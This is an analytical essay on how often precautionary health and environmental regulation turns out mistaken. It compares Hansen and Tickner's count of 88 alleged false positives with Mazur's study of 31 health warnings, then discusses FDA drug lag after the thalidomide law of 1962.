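Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner had already published the main results in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (2007). The team searched the literature for terms such as "over-regulation" and "health scares", followed up references, and interviewed experts from universities, companies, campaign groups and think tanks. Most of the cases came from a few books, including Allan Mazur's count of true and false warnings (the subject of the next section). Of the 88 entries in the chapter's full list, 28 cite the same 1998 book on "unfounded health scares", which Lieberman and Kwon wrote for the American Council on Science and Health, an advocacy group.

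A case had to meet two conditions to count as a regulatory false positive. First, regulators must have suspected that an activity was dangerous and taken measures to reduce the danger. Bans, restrictions and warning labels counted as measures, but ordering more research or putting a chemical on a watch list did not. Second, later evidence must have shown with at least "high confidence" that the activity did not pose the suspected risk. The researchers took this phrase from a scale devised for IPCC authors, on which high confidence starts at 67%.

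For each case, the researchers looked first for reviews by international bodies such as WHO. If they found no recent one, they looked for reviews by national bodies such as the US National Academy of Sciences, and then for peer-reviewed studies. When expert bodies disagreed, the researchers usually rejected the claim that the case was a false positive. They made an exception if most scientists in the field accepted an explanation of the disagreement that supported the claim.

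They then sorted the cases into six categories. The chapter shows the totals only as a bar chart, so the figures below, which add up to 88, come from counting the entries in its list.

| Category | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Unsettled ("the jury is still out") | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Never regulated | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Too narrow a definition of risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
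| Risk trade-off | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False positive | 4 | Saccharin |

The case of acid rain shows how little harm a risk had to cause to count as real. Critics had written that acid rain posed little or no threat to American forests. A 1996 government assessment found no known damage to most forests, but it did find harm to some sensitive ones, especially high-altitude spruce and fir in the eastern United States. Hansen and Tickner therefore rejected the critics' claim. Their chapter opens with the complaint that precaution leads to excessive regulation of both minor and imaginary risks, but their definition of a false positive covers only imaginary ones, so expensive regulation of a tiny risk would not count. They acknowledge that people disagree about when a regulation is excessive, and call the question highly subjective.

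In 1998 a study of 12 children suggested that the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine might be linked to autism. Large studies found no such link, and health agencies kept recommending the vaccine, so there was no regulatory mistake. But parents in Britain believed the false alarm, and vaccination rates fell. Any estimate of the harm assessors do by raising false alarms would have to include such cases. Not every case in this category was a false alarm, though, since it also includes the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that injured thousands of women.

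Critics complained that exaggerated fears of accidents had stopped the construction of American nuclear power stations after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. Hansen and Tickner answer that this complaint ignores radioactive waste and cost. Electricity companies had ordered only 11 reactors between 1975 and 1978, before the accident.

Nitrites protect cured meat from the bacterium that causes botulism, but they can also form carcinogens. In 1978 American regulators decided against banning them. Instead, they reduced the permitted amount and required manufacturers to add a compound that stops the carcinogens from forming. Within about a year, nearly all bacon was free of measurable amounts of them. Hansen and Tickner reasonably describe this as good management of two risks, though critics had called the concern about nitrites one of the greatest unfounded scares of recent times.

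### Saccharin, food irradiation and corn blight

In 1977 Canadian researchers reported that rats fed large amounts of the sweetener saccharin developed bladder cancer. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed a ban, but many dieters and diabetics objected, and Congress required a warning label instead. Later experiments indicated that high doses produced crystals in the rats' urine that irritated the bladder. This does not seem to happen in people. Congress dropped the label in 2000.

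Hansen and Tickner argue that nobody could have known in 1977 that the effect was specific to rats. They give no figure for the cost, which was probably modest because saccharin stayed on sale. They also say the episode encouraged the development of new sweeteners, since cheap saccharin had discouraged competitors. But a chemist had already discovered aspartame, the best known of these competitors, in 1965.

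Food irradiation uses radiation to kill insects and bacteria in food. The FDA allowed it for wheat, potatoes and canned bacon in the early 1960s, but withdrew permission for bacon in 1968 after finding harmful effects in animals fed irradiated food, such as fewer surviving offspring. It did not approve another use until 1983, when it allowed irradiated spices. By then, a WHO review had concluded that food treated with moderate doses was safe. The FDA also reviewed more than 400 animal studies and judged that only five were good enough to support safety on their own. Several expert bodies later reviewed the evidence and reached the same conclusion as WHO.

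No one has fully estimated what the delay cost. The US Department of Agriculture calculated that the benefits of irradiation would be 2.2 to 2.8 times the costs, and that irradiating a tenth of American poultry would save up to $50 million a year. Hansen and Tickner think the public lost less than these figures suggest because better hygiene can also prevent food poisoning. Many shoppers also did not want irradiated food.

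Hansen and Tickner counted irradiation as a false positive only for consumers' health. They could not rule out risks to workers or a greater threat of terrorism. In the nuclear power case, they had treated other risks as a reason to reject the critics' claim. If they had judged both cases by the same rule, they would have found either three false positives or possibly more than four.

Southern corn leaf blight is a fungal disease. By 1970, between 85% and 90% of American corn carried an inherited trait that saved seed companies from removing the plants' tassels by hand but made the plants vulnerable to a new strain of the fungus. *The Corn Blight Problem* (Bauer) estimates that blight, together with drought in some areas, reduced the 1970 harvest by about 15%. *Southern Corn Leaf Blight* (Bruns, 2017) puts the loss at $1 billion in the prices of the time. *The Farm Plague* (TIME, 1971) warned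 that in bad weather the disease could destroy up to half of the next crop.

The Department of Agriculture decided that farmers should plant more corn in 1971 to make up for the expected losses. The blight returned, but a cool, dry spell in July and August held it back. In late August only about 5% of the corn in the area Bauer describes was severely infected. Yields that year were the highest on record, and the country then had too much corn. Ryan and Abel (1972), in *Corn Acreage Response and the Set-Aside Program*, report that farmers planted 74.7 million acres in 1971, and the department wanted them to plant about 11 million fewer the following year. Hansen and Tickner found too little written about the episode to analyse its costs in depth.

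This case fits their definition badly because the vulnerable corn did pose the suspected risk, as the 1970 harvest had shown. The department's mistake was to plan for worse weather than occurred in 1971. Bauer thinks the disease would have spread further that year if the weather had been warmer and more humid. Farmers had also planted more resistant seed than expected, so precaution may partly explain the good harvest.

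The swine flu programme was also a response to a forecast about the next season. That leaves saccharin and food irradiation as the only confirmed cases of a government restricting a useful product, which is what critics of precaution usually complain about.

### Cox's objection

The risk analyst Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, called the count an excellent idea but objected to how the team carried it out. He argued that they had labelled highly uncertain risks as real on questionable grounds. They had treated estimates that regulators deliberately set high for safety as true values, and statistical associations as known causes. They had also taken an assumption that children swallowed contaminated soil as evidence that dioxin in the soil was dangerous. If non-existent risks could pass as real, the team would have found few false positives however many there were.

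The dioxin example probably refers to Times Beach, Missouri, which Hansen and Tickner list as a real risk. The American government bought out the town's residents in the 1980s after inspectors found dioxin in the soil. In 1991 Vernon Houk, the federal health official who had recommended the evacuation, said it now looked unnecessary. Dioxin can cause cancer in people, according to WHO's International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), so the dispute is about whether the residents would have taken in enough of it to harm them.

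Cox's complaint about associations seems to apply to homocysteine, which tends to be higher in the blood of people with heart disease. Hansen and Tickner also list it as a real risk. But large trials published in 2006 found that lowering it with vitamins did not prevent heart attacks, which suggests that it may be a sign of heart disease rather than a cause.

In their 2013 chapter, Hansen and Tickner concede that such judgements are partly subjective and that other researchers might reach somewhat different totals. They say they tried to describe their method openly enough for others to repeat it, and that they are confident in the main finding because they examined so many cases. This does not answer Cox, because a large number of cases evens out random errors but does not correct a rule that consistently favours one label.

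Still, Cox's objection may affect the number of real risks more than the number of false positives. If the evidence that a risk is real turns out to be poor, the case becomes unsettled, unless there is also strong evidence that the risk does not exist, which would make it a false positive. Times Beach might qualify as a false positive based on Houk's remark and later studies, but homocysteine could not, because no regulator had restricted anything because of it.

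In a comment published by Cambridge Network, the Scientific Alliance, a British group critical of environmental campaigners, objected to the unsettled category. It noted that the 67% threshold rests on the researchers' own judgement, and said it was indefensible to call the risks of genetically modified crops unsettled. The comment is careless in places. It says that Hansen and Tickner put the MMR vaccine in the same category, but they listed it as never regulated.

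### What four in 88 measures

Hansen and Tickner upheld 4 of the 88 accusations. Even if every label were correct, that share would not be the error rate of precautionary regulation. To measure the error rate, someone would have to list precautionary regulations, whether or not anyone had complained about them, and find out how each one turned out.

The finding of 4 in 88 is compatible with very different error rates. If governments had adopted 1,000 precautionary regulations and critics had noticed every mistake, the four confirmed cases would be the only ones, and the error rate would be 0.4%. If critics had noticed only one mistake in 50, there would be 200 mistakes, and the rate would be 20%.

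Critics could easily overlook mistaken regulations. Once a government bans a substance, companies have less reason to pay for safety studies and researchers have fewer exposed people to follow, so the evidence that would clear the substance may never appear. None of the four confirmed cases had this problem. Events settled the flu and blight cases within about a year each. Hansen and Tickner note that saccharin and food irradiation are among the most heavily tested hazards. They suggest that over-regulation "can be quickly caught", but this is true of only two of their four cases. The saccharin label lasted for 23 years, and 15 years passed between the withdrawal of irradiated bacon and the approval of irradiated spices.

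The accusations were also poorly suited to a count of mistaken regulation. Lieberman and Kwon set out to expose health scares, and a scare can be unfounded even if no government acts on it. Hansen and Tickner reject 11 cases because nobody regulated the hazard, but often the critics had not claimed that anyone did.

They also suggest reasons why they found so few false positives. One is that some companies routinely claim over-regulation, whatever the facts, to cast doubt on a hazard. Another is that regulators have concentrated on avoiding false positives, and that court challenges and cost-benefit requirements slow them down. They cite a 1987 article by Ozonoff and Boden on why health agencies prefer not to respond to a problem. If an agency confirms that a hazard exists, the public will expect it to act and may ask why it didn't act earlier, while the industry may accuse it of creating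 hysteria.

This second explanation undermines the conclusion of Hansen and colleagues that concern about false positives is not a reasonable argument against applying the precautionary principle. If mistakes were rare because regulators demanded strong evidence, regulators who acted on weaker evidence would make more of them. They might still be right to do so, since they would also miss fewer hazards. But the record of regulators who demanded strong evidence does not show how many more mistakes to expect.

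The 4.5% figure also comes from dividing by all 88 cases, although the researchers reached a verdict on the risk itself in only 32 of them, the 28 real risks and the 4 false positives. Dividing by 32 gives 12.5%, nearly three times as high. This is not an error rate either, because the cases still come from accusations and the researchers could call a risk real even if no government had regulated it.

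There are also 32 unsettled cases, which could change this share a great deal. It would fall to 4 in 64, or about 6%, if all of them proved to be real risks, and rise to 36 in 64, or about 56%, if all of them proved harmless and governments had regulated every one. A harmless substance may also stay unsettled for longer than a dangerous one, because it is hard to prove that something has no effect. When Hansen and Tickner wrote, IARC had classified only one substance as probably not carcinogenic to humans.

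### Unsettled cases reconsidered

Hansen and Tickner list mad cow disease among the cases where the jury is still out, but it was arguably settled all along. The agency's 2001 volume had presented the disease as a hazard that governments were too slow to recognise, and by 2013 its human form had killed more than 170 people in Britain.

The evidence on Teflon has moved towards a real risk. In 2004 the American Council on Science and Health named harm from Teflon as one of the year's top unfounded scares. Manufacturers had long used a chemical called PFOA to make Teflon, and in 2023 IARC classified PFOA as carcinogenic to humans. A finished pan contains little or none of it, so the council's view was reasonable for cooking. It was wrong for the product as a whole, because the people most at risk were factory workers and those whose drinking water the factories had polluted.

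The FDA banned cyclamates, a group of sweeteners, in 1969 after rats fed a mixture of cyclamate and saccharin developed bladder tumours. In 1985 a committee of the National Academy of Sciences concluded that the evidence did not show that cyclamate causes cancer by itself, although it might strengthen the effect of other carcinogens. The European Union allows it in food within limits, but the American ban remains. Because the original fear was that cyclamate caused cancer, this looks like a fifth false positive, and a more serious one than saccharin because the product disappeared from American shops. Counting cyclamates as a false positive, and Teflon and mad cow disease as real risks, changes the share of false positives from 4 in 32 to 5 in 35, or about 14%.

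Mobile phones are harder to reclassify. When Hansen and Tickner wrote, most reviews had found no danger from less than ten years of use, but researchers had too little evidence about longer use or about children. In 2011 IARC classified the radio waves that phones emit as possibly carcinogenic, partly because some studies had found more brain tumours among the heaviest users. A 2024 review of 63 articles, commissioned by WHO, found no increase in brain tumours among phone users, even after ten years or more of use, and rated the certainty of this evidence as moderate.

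A 2025 review of animal experiments, also commissioned by WHO, was less reassuring. It found strong evidence that radio waves caused certain brain and heart tumours in male rats. In the best-known of these experiments, researchers exposed the rats' whole bodies for about nine hours a day, so the result may have little bearing on people who hold a phone to one ear. But a cautious reviewer still has a reason to leave the case unsettled.

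Even conclusive evidence that phones do not cause cancer would add little to the count of false positives, because most governments have limited phones' emissions only to prevent heating, not to prevent cancer. A few have gone further. In 2014, for example, Belgium banned the sale of phones designed for children under seven, and that ban could become a false positive. In most other countries, the fear of mobile phones would be, like the MMR scare, an alarm that regulators never acted on.

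## Mazur's count of true and false warnings, and why the two counts differ

In *True Warnings and False Alarms* (Mazur, 2010; first published in 2004), Allan Mazur, a sociologist at Syracuse University, examined whether 31 American health warnings from 1948 to 1971 had turned out to be true. According to a review of the same title in *Resources*, the magazine of the institute that published the book, he judged 18 to be valid and 13 not, which makes about 42% of them false alarms. Hansen and Tickner's list of complaints could not show how often warnings prove false, because it left out every warning that critics accepted.

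Mazur took the warnings from *Technology and Social Shock* (1977), in which Edward Lawless and his team described technologies that had alarmed the American public. The team found more than 200 such episodes since the Second World War and chose 45 to study in detail. They wanted a representative set but did not follow strict selection rules, and they left out workplace dangers. Mazur then dropped the cases that did not involve a serious threat to health, such as a dispute over whether an antique statue was genuine. His list includes the polio vaccine, medical x-rays and injuries on synthetic turf.

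Some of these alarms began after people or animals had already been hurt. Smog killed about 20 people in Donora, Pennsylvania, in 1948, thousands of babies were born with deformities before doctors identified the drug thalidomide as the cause, and nerve gas from an army test site in Utah killed thousands of sheep. An alarm raised after the harm is almost certain to be "true", but it is closer to a missed warning than a successful forecast. Removing these three cases from the 18 true alarms would raise the share of false alarms to 13 in 28, or 46%.

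### How Mazur reached his verdicts

Mazur relied on scientific and government reports and interviews with experts rather than assessing the science himself. He generally accepted the position of bodies such as the National Academy of Sciences, even where some scientists dissented. He thought a determined researcher could find an expert to defend almost any of the warnings, so he did not consider disagreement alone a reason to leave a case undecided.

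Where the evidence was inconclusive, Mazur went by what regulators did. Nobody knew whether very low doses of x-rays were harmful, but he counted the warning as true because American rules required nuclear operators to keep public exposure "as low as reasonably achievable". This approach has a serious drawback for anyone who wants to know how often precaution is mistaken. If regulators restrict something harmless because they lack evidence, Mazur's method counts the warning as true rather than as a mistake.

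His verdicts are easier to accept for shoe-fitting fluoroscopes, x-ray machines that let shop customers see their feet inside new shoes. In *Why Do We Worry about Trace Poisons?*, Mazur (1996) remembers looking into one as a child. Scientists already accepted that high doses of radiation cause cancer, and those who warned about the machines had no earlier quarrel with the manufacturers or the shoe trade.

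The warning about fluoridation, or adding fluoride to drinking water to prevent tooth decay, came instead from political activists in Wisconsin with no scientific training, who objected to "rat poison" in the water. Prominent opponents distrusted big government and the aluminium industry, which they accused of getting rid of its waste through the public water supply. Most experts have since concluded that fluoridation is safe and reduces decay, so the warning was a false alarm by Mazur's standard.

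A false alarm can have been reasonable at the time. The US Public Health Service began a ten-year trial of fluoridation in 1945, but gave in to enthusiastic dentists and supported fluoridation nationally before the trial ended. The evidence of safety in 1951 consisted largely of crude comparisons between towns with different natural levels of fluoride. Mazur calls the early promoters reckless and doubts that regulators would approve the proposal today on the same data. By the 1990s the evidence of safety was much stronger.

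Such verdicts are not final either. In 2024 the US National Toxicology Program concluded, with moderate confidence, that drinking water with more than 1.5 milligrams of fluoride per litre is linked to lower IQ in children. American towns now aim for 0.7 milligrams per litre, and the programme had too little evidence to say whether that amount has any effect. Mazur's verdict on fluoridation depends on the dose, though it may well hold up.

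### Early signs of a true warning

Mazur asked whether a reader could have told the true warnings from the false ones at the start. Resources reports that warnings proved true more often when the news came from normal research at a recognised scientific institution than when it came from a government official or a campaign group. Mazur treated whoever informed the first journalist as the source. Research counted as normal only if people with doctorates or medical degrees did it at a recognised institution and reported it in a recognised publication, usually after peer review.

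The method partly guarantees this result, because Mazur relied on established scientific bodies to decide which warnings were true, and those bodies are more likely to agree with warnings from established scientists. If those scientists all overlooked a hazard, Mazur would have counted a campaigner's correct warning about it as a false alarm. The result is still plausible, since peer review should catch some mistaken findings before newspapers report them.

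Warnings were also more likely to prove true if they appeared alone than if the news was already full of other health scares. After one frightening story, journalists may print a second with less evidence behind it. But a cluster of warnings can also be justified. After thalidomide, doctors had good reason to look for other drugs that harm unborn children, and a warning about one of them would not have been weaker because it came during a scare.

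Campaigners' arguments were a poor guide to who was right. Mazur notes that the movements against fluoridation and against fallout from nuclear tests made nearly identical claims, although the first drew its members from the political right and the second from the left. Both objected that the authorities were exposing whole populations to small amounts of something known to be dangerous in large amounts. Scientists have since linked fallout to thyroid cancer but have not confirmed the main fears about fluoridation.

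Mazur had expected heavily promoted warnings to be false more often, but Resources reports that they were "no more or less likely to be valid" than those that got routine coverage. But all 31 warnings had made the news, so the finding doesn't cover warnings that journalists ignored. With so few cases, Mazur could also easily have missed a real difference, just as a laboratory testing 50 rats can miss a carcinogen.

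The small number of cases also weakens the two positive findings. Suppose that 16 of the warnings came from recognised institutions and 12 of them were true, while only 6 of the other 15 were. These invented figures give success rates of 75% and 40%, but if the source made no difference, a gap at least that large in either direction would still appear about 7% of the time. If new evidence then showed that one of the 12 true warnings was a false alarm, that chance would rise to about 16%. Testing several possible signs on the same cases also makes it more likely that one will appear to work by luck.

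Even the overall share of false alarms is uncertain. If the 31 cases were a random sample of publicised health warnings, the 95% confidence interval for that share would run from about 26% to 59%. They were not a random sample, so the true uncertainty is larger.

### DDT, the exception that mattered most

DDT was a cheap insecticide that had saved millions of lives by controlling malaria. In 1962 Rachel Carson's book *Silent Spring* warned that it and other pesticides were killing birds and might be giving people cancer. Carson had some scientific training, but *Resources* reports that Mazur considered her a journalist and citizen, since she did not do research at a scientific institution.

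Carson's warning also followed other alarms. Many of her readers remembered thalidomide and the 1959 scare over weedkiller in cranberries, and they had learned from the protests against fallout to fear traces of poison. Mazur points out that Carson used this fear deliberately. She compared pesticides with radiation throughout the book, and in its opening chapter a white powder falls on a town like snow before the animals and people sicken.

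A reader who relied on Mazur's signs in 1962 would therefore have dismissed a warning that was largely right. Researchers later found that a breakdown product of DDT thins the eggshells of birds of prey, and the United States banned most uses in 1972. The claim about cancer took longer to gain support, and IARC did not classify DDT as probably carcinogenic to humans until 2015.

Whether a warning shows the first sign depends on how far back a coder traces the information. Carson drew on published research, including work at Michigan State University on robins that died after the campus elms were sprayed. DDT fits the pattern if the ornithologists who did that research, rather than Carson, count as the source. But a researcher who already knows the outcome may trace the information further back for the warnings that proved true.

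Resources compares Mazur's signs to a bookmaker's odds, which are useful over many races but cannot predict which horse will win. The comparison is fair, but a rule that is right about most warnings can still do badly if it is wrong about the most important ones. Missing a warning about DDT, for example, would have done far more harm than missing one about most of the other hazards on the list.

### Why one count found 42% and the other under 5%

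The two studies seem to disagree by a factor of nine, but they divided different things by different totals.

| | Mazur | Hansen and Tickner |
|---|---|---|
| **Unit counted** | A public warning about a threat to health | An allegation that a government took needless precautions |
| **How cases were chosen** | Health warnings from Lawless's collection of news stories | Searches for alleged mistakes, plus interviews |
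| **Was regulation required?** | No | Yes, to count as a false positive |
| **Unsettled cases** | Judged true or false from expert opinion or regulatory practice | Put in a separate category, with 32 cases |
| **Result** | 13 of 31 warnings false (42%) | 4 of 88 allegations confirmed (4.5%) |

None of the four confirmed false positives is among Mazur's 31 warnings. The swine flu programme and the saccharin label came after the period he studied, and food irradiation is not on his list. Lawless described the corn blight, but Mazur left it out because it did not seriously threaten human health.

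Seven of the 88 entries in Hansen and Tickner's list cite Mazur's book for the claim that the hazard was a false alarm. Hansen and Tickner did not confirm any of the seven as false alarms. They rejected two of these, Chemical Mace (a spray used by police) and laundry detergents, because no government had regulated the products. Those two rejections do not contradict Mazur, who counted warnings whether or not anyone had acted on them.

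The studies classified the cranberry scare differently because they treat uncertainty differently. In November 1959, shortly before Thanksgiving, the American health secretary announced that some cranberries contained aminotriazole, a weedkiller that had caused thyroid cancer in rats. Mazur counted this as a false alarm, while Hansen and Tickner considered the question unresolved. In 2001 IARC decided that it could not classify the chemical, because the tumours in rats seemed to come from a disturbance of thyroid hormones that is less likely to cause cancer in people. That is enough to call the warning false if the only choices are true and false, but a researcher who requires high confidence that there is no danger could reasonably want more evidence.

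The studies categorized mercury differently, and a broader category is more likely to include a real danger to someone. Mazur lists mercury pollution from industry and mercury in tuna separately. The tuna scare began in December 1970, when the FDA recalled about a million cans. Hansen and Tickner have a single entry for mercury in fish, which they call a real risk. A person who occasionally eats canned tuna has little to fear, but the FDA still advises pregnant women to avoid a few kinds of fish high in mercury, including bigeye tuna.

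Hansen and Tickner also call the seasoning monosodium glutamate (MSG), another of the seven, a real risk. In the late 1960s, people feared that it caused headaches and flushing after restaurant meals and that it might damage babies' brains. A 1995 review for the FDA accepted that some people may have brief symptoms after swallowing at least 3 grams without food, but a typical serving contains less than half a gram. The label is correct if that counts as a real risk, but most people who heard the original warnings would probably consider them exaggerated. This gives some support to Cox's complaint that the team was too ready to call risks real.

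These disagreements change how individual cases are classified but explain little of the gap between 42% and 4.5%. Most of the gap arises because one count started from a list of warnings and the other from a list of accusations against regulators. Someone deciding how much to trust a new warning should start from Mazur's figure, with its wide margin of error, because his list consists of warnings.

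### What neither study measured

Like Hansen and Tickner's figure, Mazur's is not the error rate of precautionary regulation, since he included warnings that led to no regulation.

Neither study counted the hazards that nobody warned about. In 1944 doctors shrank Mazur's infected tonsils with x-rays, as they did for thousands of other children, and researchers found only decades later that the treatment caused thyroid cancer. The pathologist Harrison Martland had been publishing evidence since 1925 that tiny amounts of radium were killing women who painted luminous watch dials, but he aimed his wider criticism at quacks who sold radioactive water and did not question his colleagues' use of x-rays. A collection of public alarms from the 1940s would have contained no warning about the tonsil treatment. The library magazine *Choice* observed in a review of Mazur's book that no comparable study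 exists of true warnings that people ignored.

The studies also gave every case the same weight, so injuries on synthetic turf matter as much as asbestos in Mazur's count. By the formula in the first section, a record of 18 true warnings and 13 false ones is worth having if the average loss prevented by a true warning is more than 72% of the average cost of a false alarm. Asbestos alone could meet that condition for the whole list if the warning came before most of the damage was done.

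### Designing a better count

Researchers could avoid most of these problems by drawing cases from a list that exists whether or not anyone has raised an alarm, such as a government inventory of the chemicals on sale in 1980. They would search the records for chemicals that assessors had warned about before a fixed date, then take one random sample from those with a warning and another from those without.

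Suppose the inventory contains 10,000 chemicals, of which 500 had prompted a warning, and the researchers examine 200 chemicals with a warning and 200 without. If 80 of the 200 warnings (40%) were false, there were about 200 false alarms among the 500. If 4 of the 200 chemicals without a warning (2%) proved dangerous, there were about 190 missed warnings among the other 9,500. The two errors would be about equally common, even though the percentages make false alarms look like the bigger problem. The estimate of missed warnings would be rough, with a 95% confidence interval from about 50 to 480, so the sample of chemicals without a warning should be much larger than the other sample.

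The experts who judge each chemical should not know whether anyone had warned about it, because knowing could influence how they read ambiguous evidence. They should also give a probability of harm instead of a verdict, so that cases like the cranberry weedkiller add something to the total without being forced into a category. For each chemical, economists and epidemiologists would estimate how much damage it did or would have done, and what people lost by avoiding it. To find the error rate of precautionary regulation, the researchers would repeat the exercise with rules drawn at random from an official register.

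Many of the chemicals would need new tests, especially those nobody had suspected and those governments banned before anyone studied them thoroughly. At $3 million per two-year rat study, testing all 400 chemicals in the example could cost $1.2 billion. A cheaper version could start with chemicals that laboratories have already tested, but laboratories tend to test chemicals they suspect, so this would bring back some of the original bias.

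Random sampling also works badly for rare disasters. If one chemical in 10,000 did more harm than all the others together, a sample of 200 would have only a 2% chance of including it, and the researchers would usually conclude that missed warnings did little harm. They would have to add every known large disaster to the sample by hand and count each one once, instead of scaling it up as they would a sampled case.

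## Drug approval, where the cost of too much caution is hidden

A company that wants to sell a new medicine in the United States must first convince the FDA that it is safe and effective. The FDA both judges the risk and decides what to do about it, so it warns by refusing or delaying a drug. It raises a false alarm when it keeps out a drug that would have done more good than harm, and misses a warning when it approves one that does more harm than good.

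With medicines, people tend to notice the missed warning. A harmful drug has a brand name, an approval date and patients who know they took it. If a man dies of a heart attack while the FDA is still reviewing a drug that could have saved him, his death is recorded as heart disease, and his family may never learn that the drug existed. The political scientist Seidman described how this affected Congress in *The Politics of Policy Analysis* (1977). Grieving families could testify about a harmful drug, but nobody could say which patients had died for lack of a useful one.

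### Thalidomide and the law of 1962

A West German company began selling the sedative thalidomide in 1957. Women in many countries took it during pregnancy, and about 10,000 babies were born with missing limbs or other defects before the company withdrew it in November 1961. An American firm had applied in September 1960 to sell it in the United States. At the time, a company could start selling a new drug after 60 days unless the FDA objected. Frances Kelsey, the medical officer in charge, kept objecting that the firm had not tested the drug properly. Her first specific worry was nerve damage, since nobody yet knew about the birth defects. President John F. Kennedy later gave her a medal.

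Kelsey could not stop the drug from reaching Americans as an experiment. According to Seidman, about 1,200 doctors received more than 2.5 million tablets and gave them to some 20,000 patients, including 624 reported as pregnant. Ten deformed babies were born to women who took these tablets early in pregnancy. The doctors had no legal duty to tell patients that the drug was experimental.

In 1962 Congress unanimously passed a law that tightened the rules on testing drugs in people. It also required companies to show through well-controlled studies that a new drug worked. This second requirement would not have kept out thalidomide, because it was an effective sedative, but it made drugs much more expensive to develop. The manufacturer Parke-Davis submitted 430 pages for a drug it marketed in 1958, and about 72,000 pages for an anaesthetic in 1968.

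### Which decisions Congress investigated

Alexander Schmidt, who ran the FDA from 1973 to 1976, said the agency could not find one congressional hearing in its history that had investigated its failure to approve a drug. Hearings criticising approvals had been so frequent over the previous ten years that the agency had not tried to count them. He said the message "could not be clearer". Many articles on drug regulation repeat the remark, often without a source. Seidman takes it from page 207 of the published record of Senate hearings on drug research in 1974.

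Other testimony that year shows how officials thought about the two errors. In a written statement printed in the U.S. Senate's *Examination of the Pharmaceutical Industry, 1973-74* (1974), Schmidt said that in difficult cases "we will knowingly err in the direction of assuring safety". Richard Crout, head of the FDA's drug bureau, told the senators that no responsible manager wanted "another thalidomide weighing on our consciences".

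Schmidt was defending the FDA against Congress when he made this complaint, so he had an interest in making it, and it needs some qualification. Seidman mentions evidence that congressional interest helped to get at least one drug approved, the Parkinson's disease treatment L-dopa. Senator Edward Kennedy also opened the August 1974 hearings by noting complaints that the FDA's slowness deprived Americans of treatments available abroad. So Congress had heard about delay in general, even if it had never investigated a particular refusal.

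Some FDA reviewers, by contrast, felt pressure to approve drugs. Ten current employees and one former employee testified on 15 August 1974. Kennedy summarised their evidence the next day, saying that managers never overturned their recommendations to approve a drug and questioned their judgement only when they recommended against one. Crout denied that the agency treated the two kinds of recommendation differently. A government investigation reported in 1977 that senior officials had moved reviewers whom they thought too hostile to drug companies, sometimes unlawfully. It found that the industry did not dominate the FDA and that the officials had acted on their own belief that the agency should approve drugs more readily.

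Reviewers therefore faced other pressures besides blame from Congress. To find out whether the FDA was too cautious overall, researchers had to look at which drugs reached patients and when.

### Comparing American and British medicine cabinets

Drug lag is the delay between when a useful drug is, or could be, available in one country and when another country approves it. The pharmacologist William Wardell measured it by comparing the United States with Britain, where rules had tightened less after thalidomide. Of the new drugs he listed for 1962 to 1971, nearly four times as many were available only in Britain as only in the United States.

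A longer list of drugs is not necessarily better, so Wardell also reviewed the medical evidence on most of them and surveyed doctors. British doctors considered the drugs important. Most American doctors had not heard of them, but those who had generally wanted them approved. Wardell found that side effects had caused little extra harm in Britain, and concluded that the United States had lost more than it gained by being more cautious.

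Schmidt replied that every country lacks some drugs that others have. Five foreign countries had introduced 590 drugs between 1960 and 1973 that Americans could not buy, but Britain had only 186 of them. He argued that most of the 590 were duplicates of drugs already on the American market. In 1973 the FDA had claimed that Americans were missing no significant drug known to be safe and effective. Seidman points out that this is nearly true by definition, because the FDA did not count a drug as known to be safe and effective until the evidence met its own standards. In September 1974 Crout retracted the claim and accepted that some foreign drugs offered real, if modest, improvements.

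Some of the lag had little to do with the 1962 law. Several FDA employees told Seidman that one official with the power to block heart drugs distrusted the companies and thought there were enough drugs already. The FDA approved no new heart drugs from 1968 to 1972. It then reorganised the office, and Wardell testified in 1974 that the agency had improved markedly.

The drugs that Wardell and others cited as evidence of the lag included practolol and oxprenolol, two beta-blockers, which slow the heart and lower blood pressure. Propranolol, the only beta-blocker on the American market, was risky for people with asthma, some of whom could take practolol instead. The FDA kept practolol off the market because it had been linked to cancer in animals, and oxprenolol because it was chemically similar. An industry scientist complained to the U.S. Senate that the agency was withholding a useful drug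 on "a thin line of a possible harmful effect". Within a few years, British doctors found that practolol could damage the eyes and the lining of the abdomen. Some patients lost their sight, and the manufacturer withdrew the tablets.

The FDA was right to keep practolol out, though for the wrong reason, much as Kelsey's first concern about thalidomide was nerve damage. But British doctors kept using oxprenolol for many years, so the caution about it looks more like a false alarm. Wardell also made the comparison too early to include practolol's worst effects. Such a comparison includes a new drug's benefits soon after doctors start using it, but may miss harms that take years to appear.

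### Peltzman's estimate of what the law cost

In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, the economist Peltzman (1973) estimated the law's total cost to consumers, whereas Wardell had looked at particular drugs. The number of new chemical compounds introduced as drugs had fallen from about 42 a year between 1951 and 1962 to about 16 a year between 1963 and 1970. Peltzman attributed most of the fall to the law.

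Peltzman estimated the law's benefit from sales. If companies had been deceiving doctors about useless drugs before 1962, doctors should have stopped prescribing them as they learned the truth. But demand for a typical new drug was almost as high four years after its launch as at the start. He concluded that the law had little waste to prevent, and valued this benefit at about $100 million a year. He put the cost of having fewer new drugs and less information about them at $300 million to $400 million a year, and the cost of weaker competition at about $50 million. The net loss was equivalent to a 5% to 10% tax on drug purchases.

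The FDA objected that the decline in new drugs had begun in the late 1950s and had also happened in other countries. Peltzman's averages can hide an early decline, because he grouped the years 1959 to 1962 together. But he had also used the growth in drug sales to predict how many drugs companies would introduce, and found that they introduced fewer than predicted after 1962. Economists who later used Britain as a comparison found that the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States during the 1960s and about threefold in Britain. If the British fall shows what would have happened anyway, American regulation roughly halved the productivity of research, a smaller effect than the raw American figures suggest.

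Peltzman's estimate of the benefit is less convincing, because it treats steady sales as evidence that a drug works, and doctors may go on prescribing a useless drug. Schmidt gave the example of diethylstilbestrol (DES), a synthetic hormone that doctors prescribed to prevent miscarriages. A controlled trial in Chicago, published in 1953, found that it did not work, but many doctors kept prescribing it. In 1971 researchers linked it to a rare vaginal cancer in the daughters of women who had taken it.

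### Counting the deaths from a delay

In 1974 the president of the drug manufacturers' association told the U.S. Senate that a one-year delay in polio vaccines or blood-pressure drugs would probably have killed more people than experimental drugs had in a century. He gave no calculation. Such an estimate needs an effect size, a number of patients and a starting date, and the starting date can matter most.

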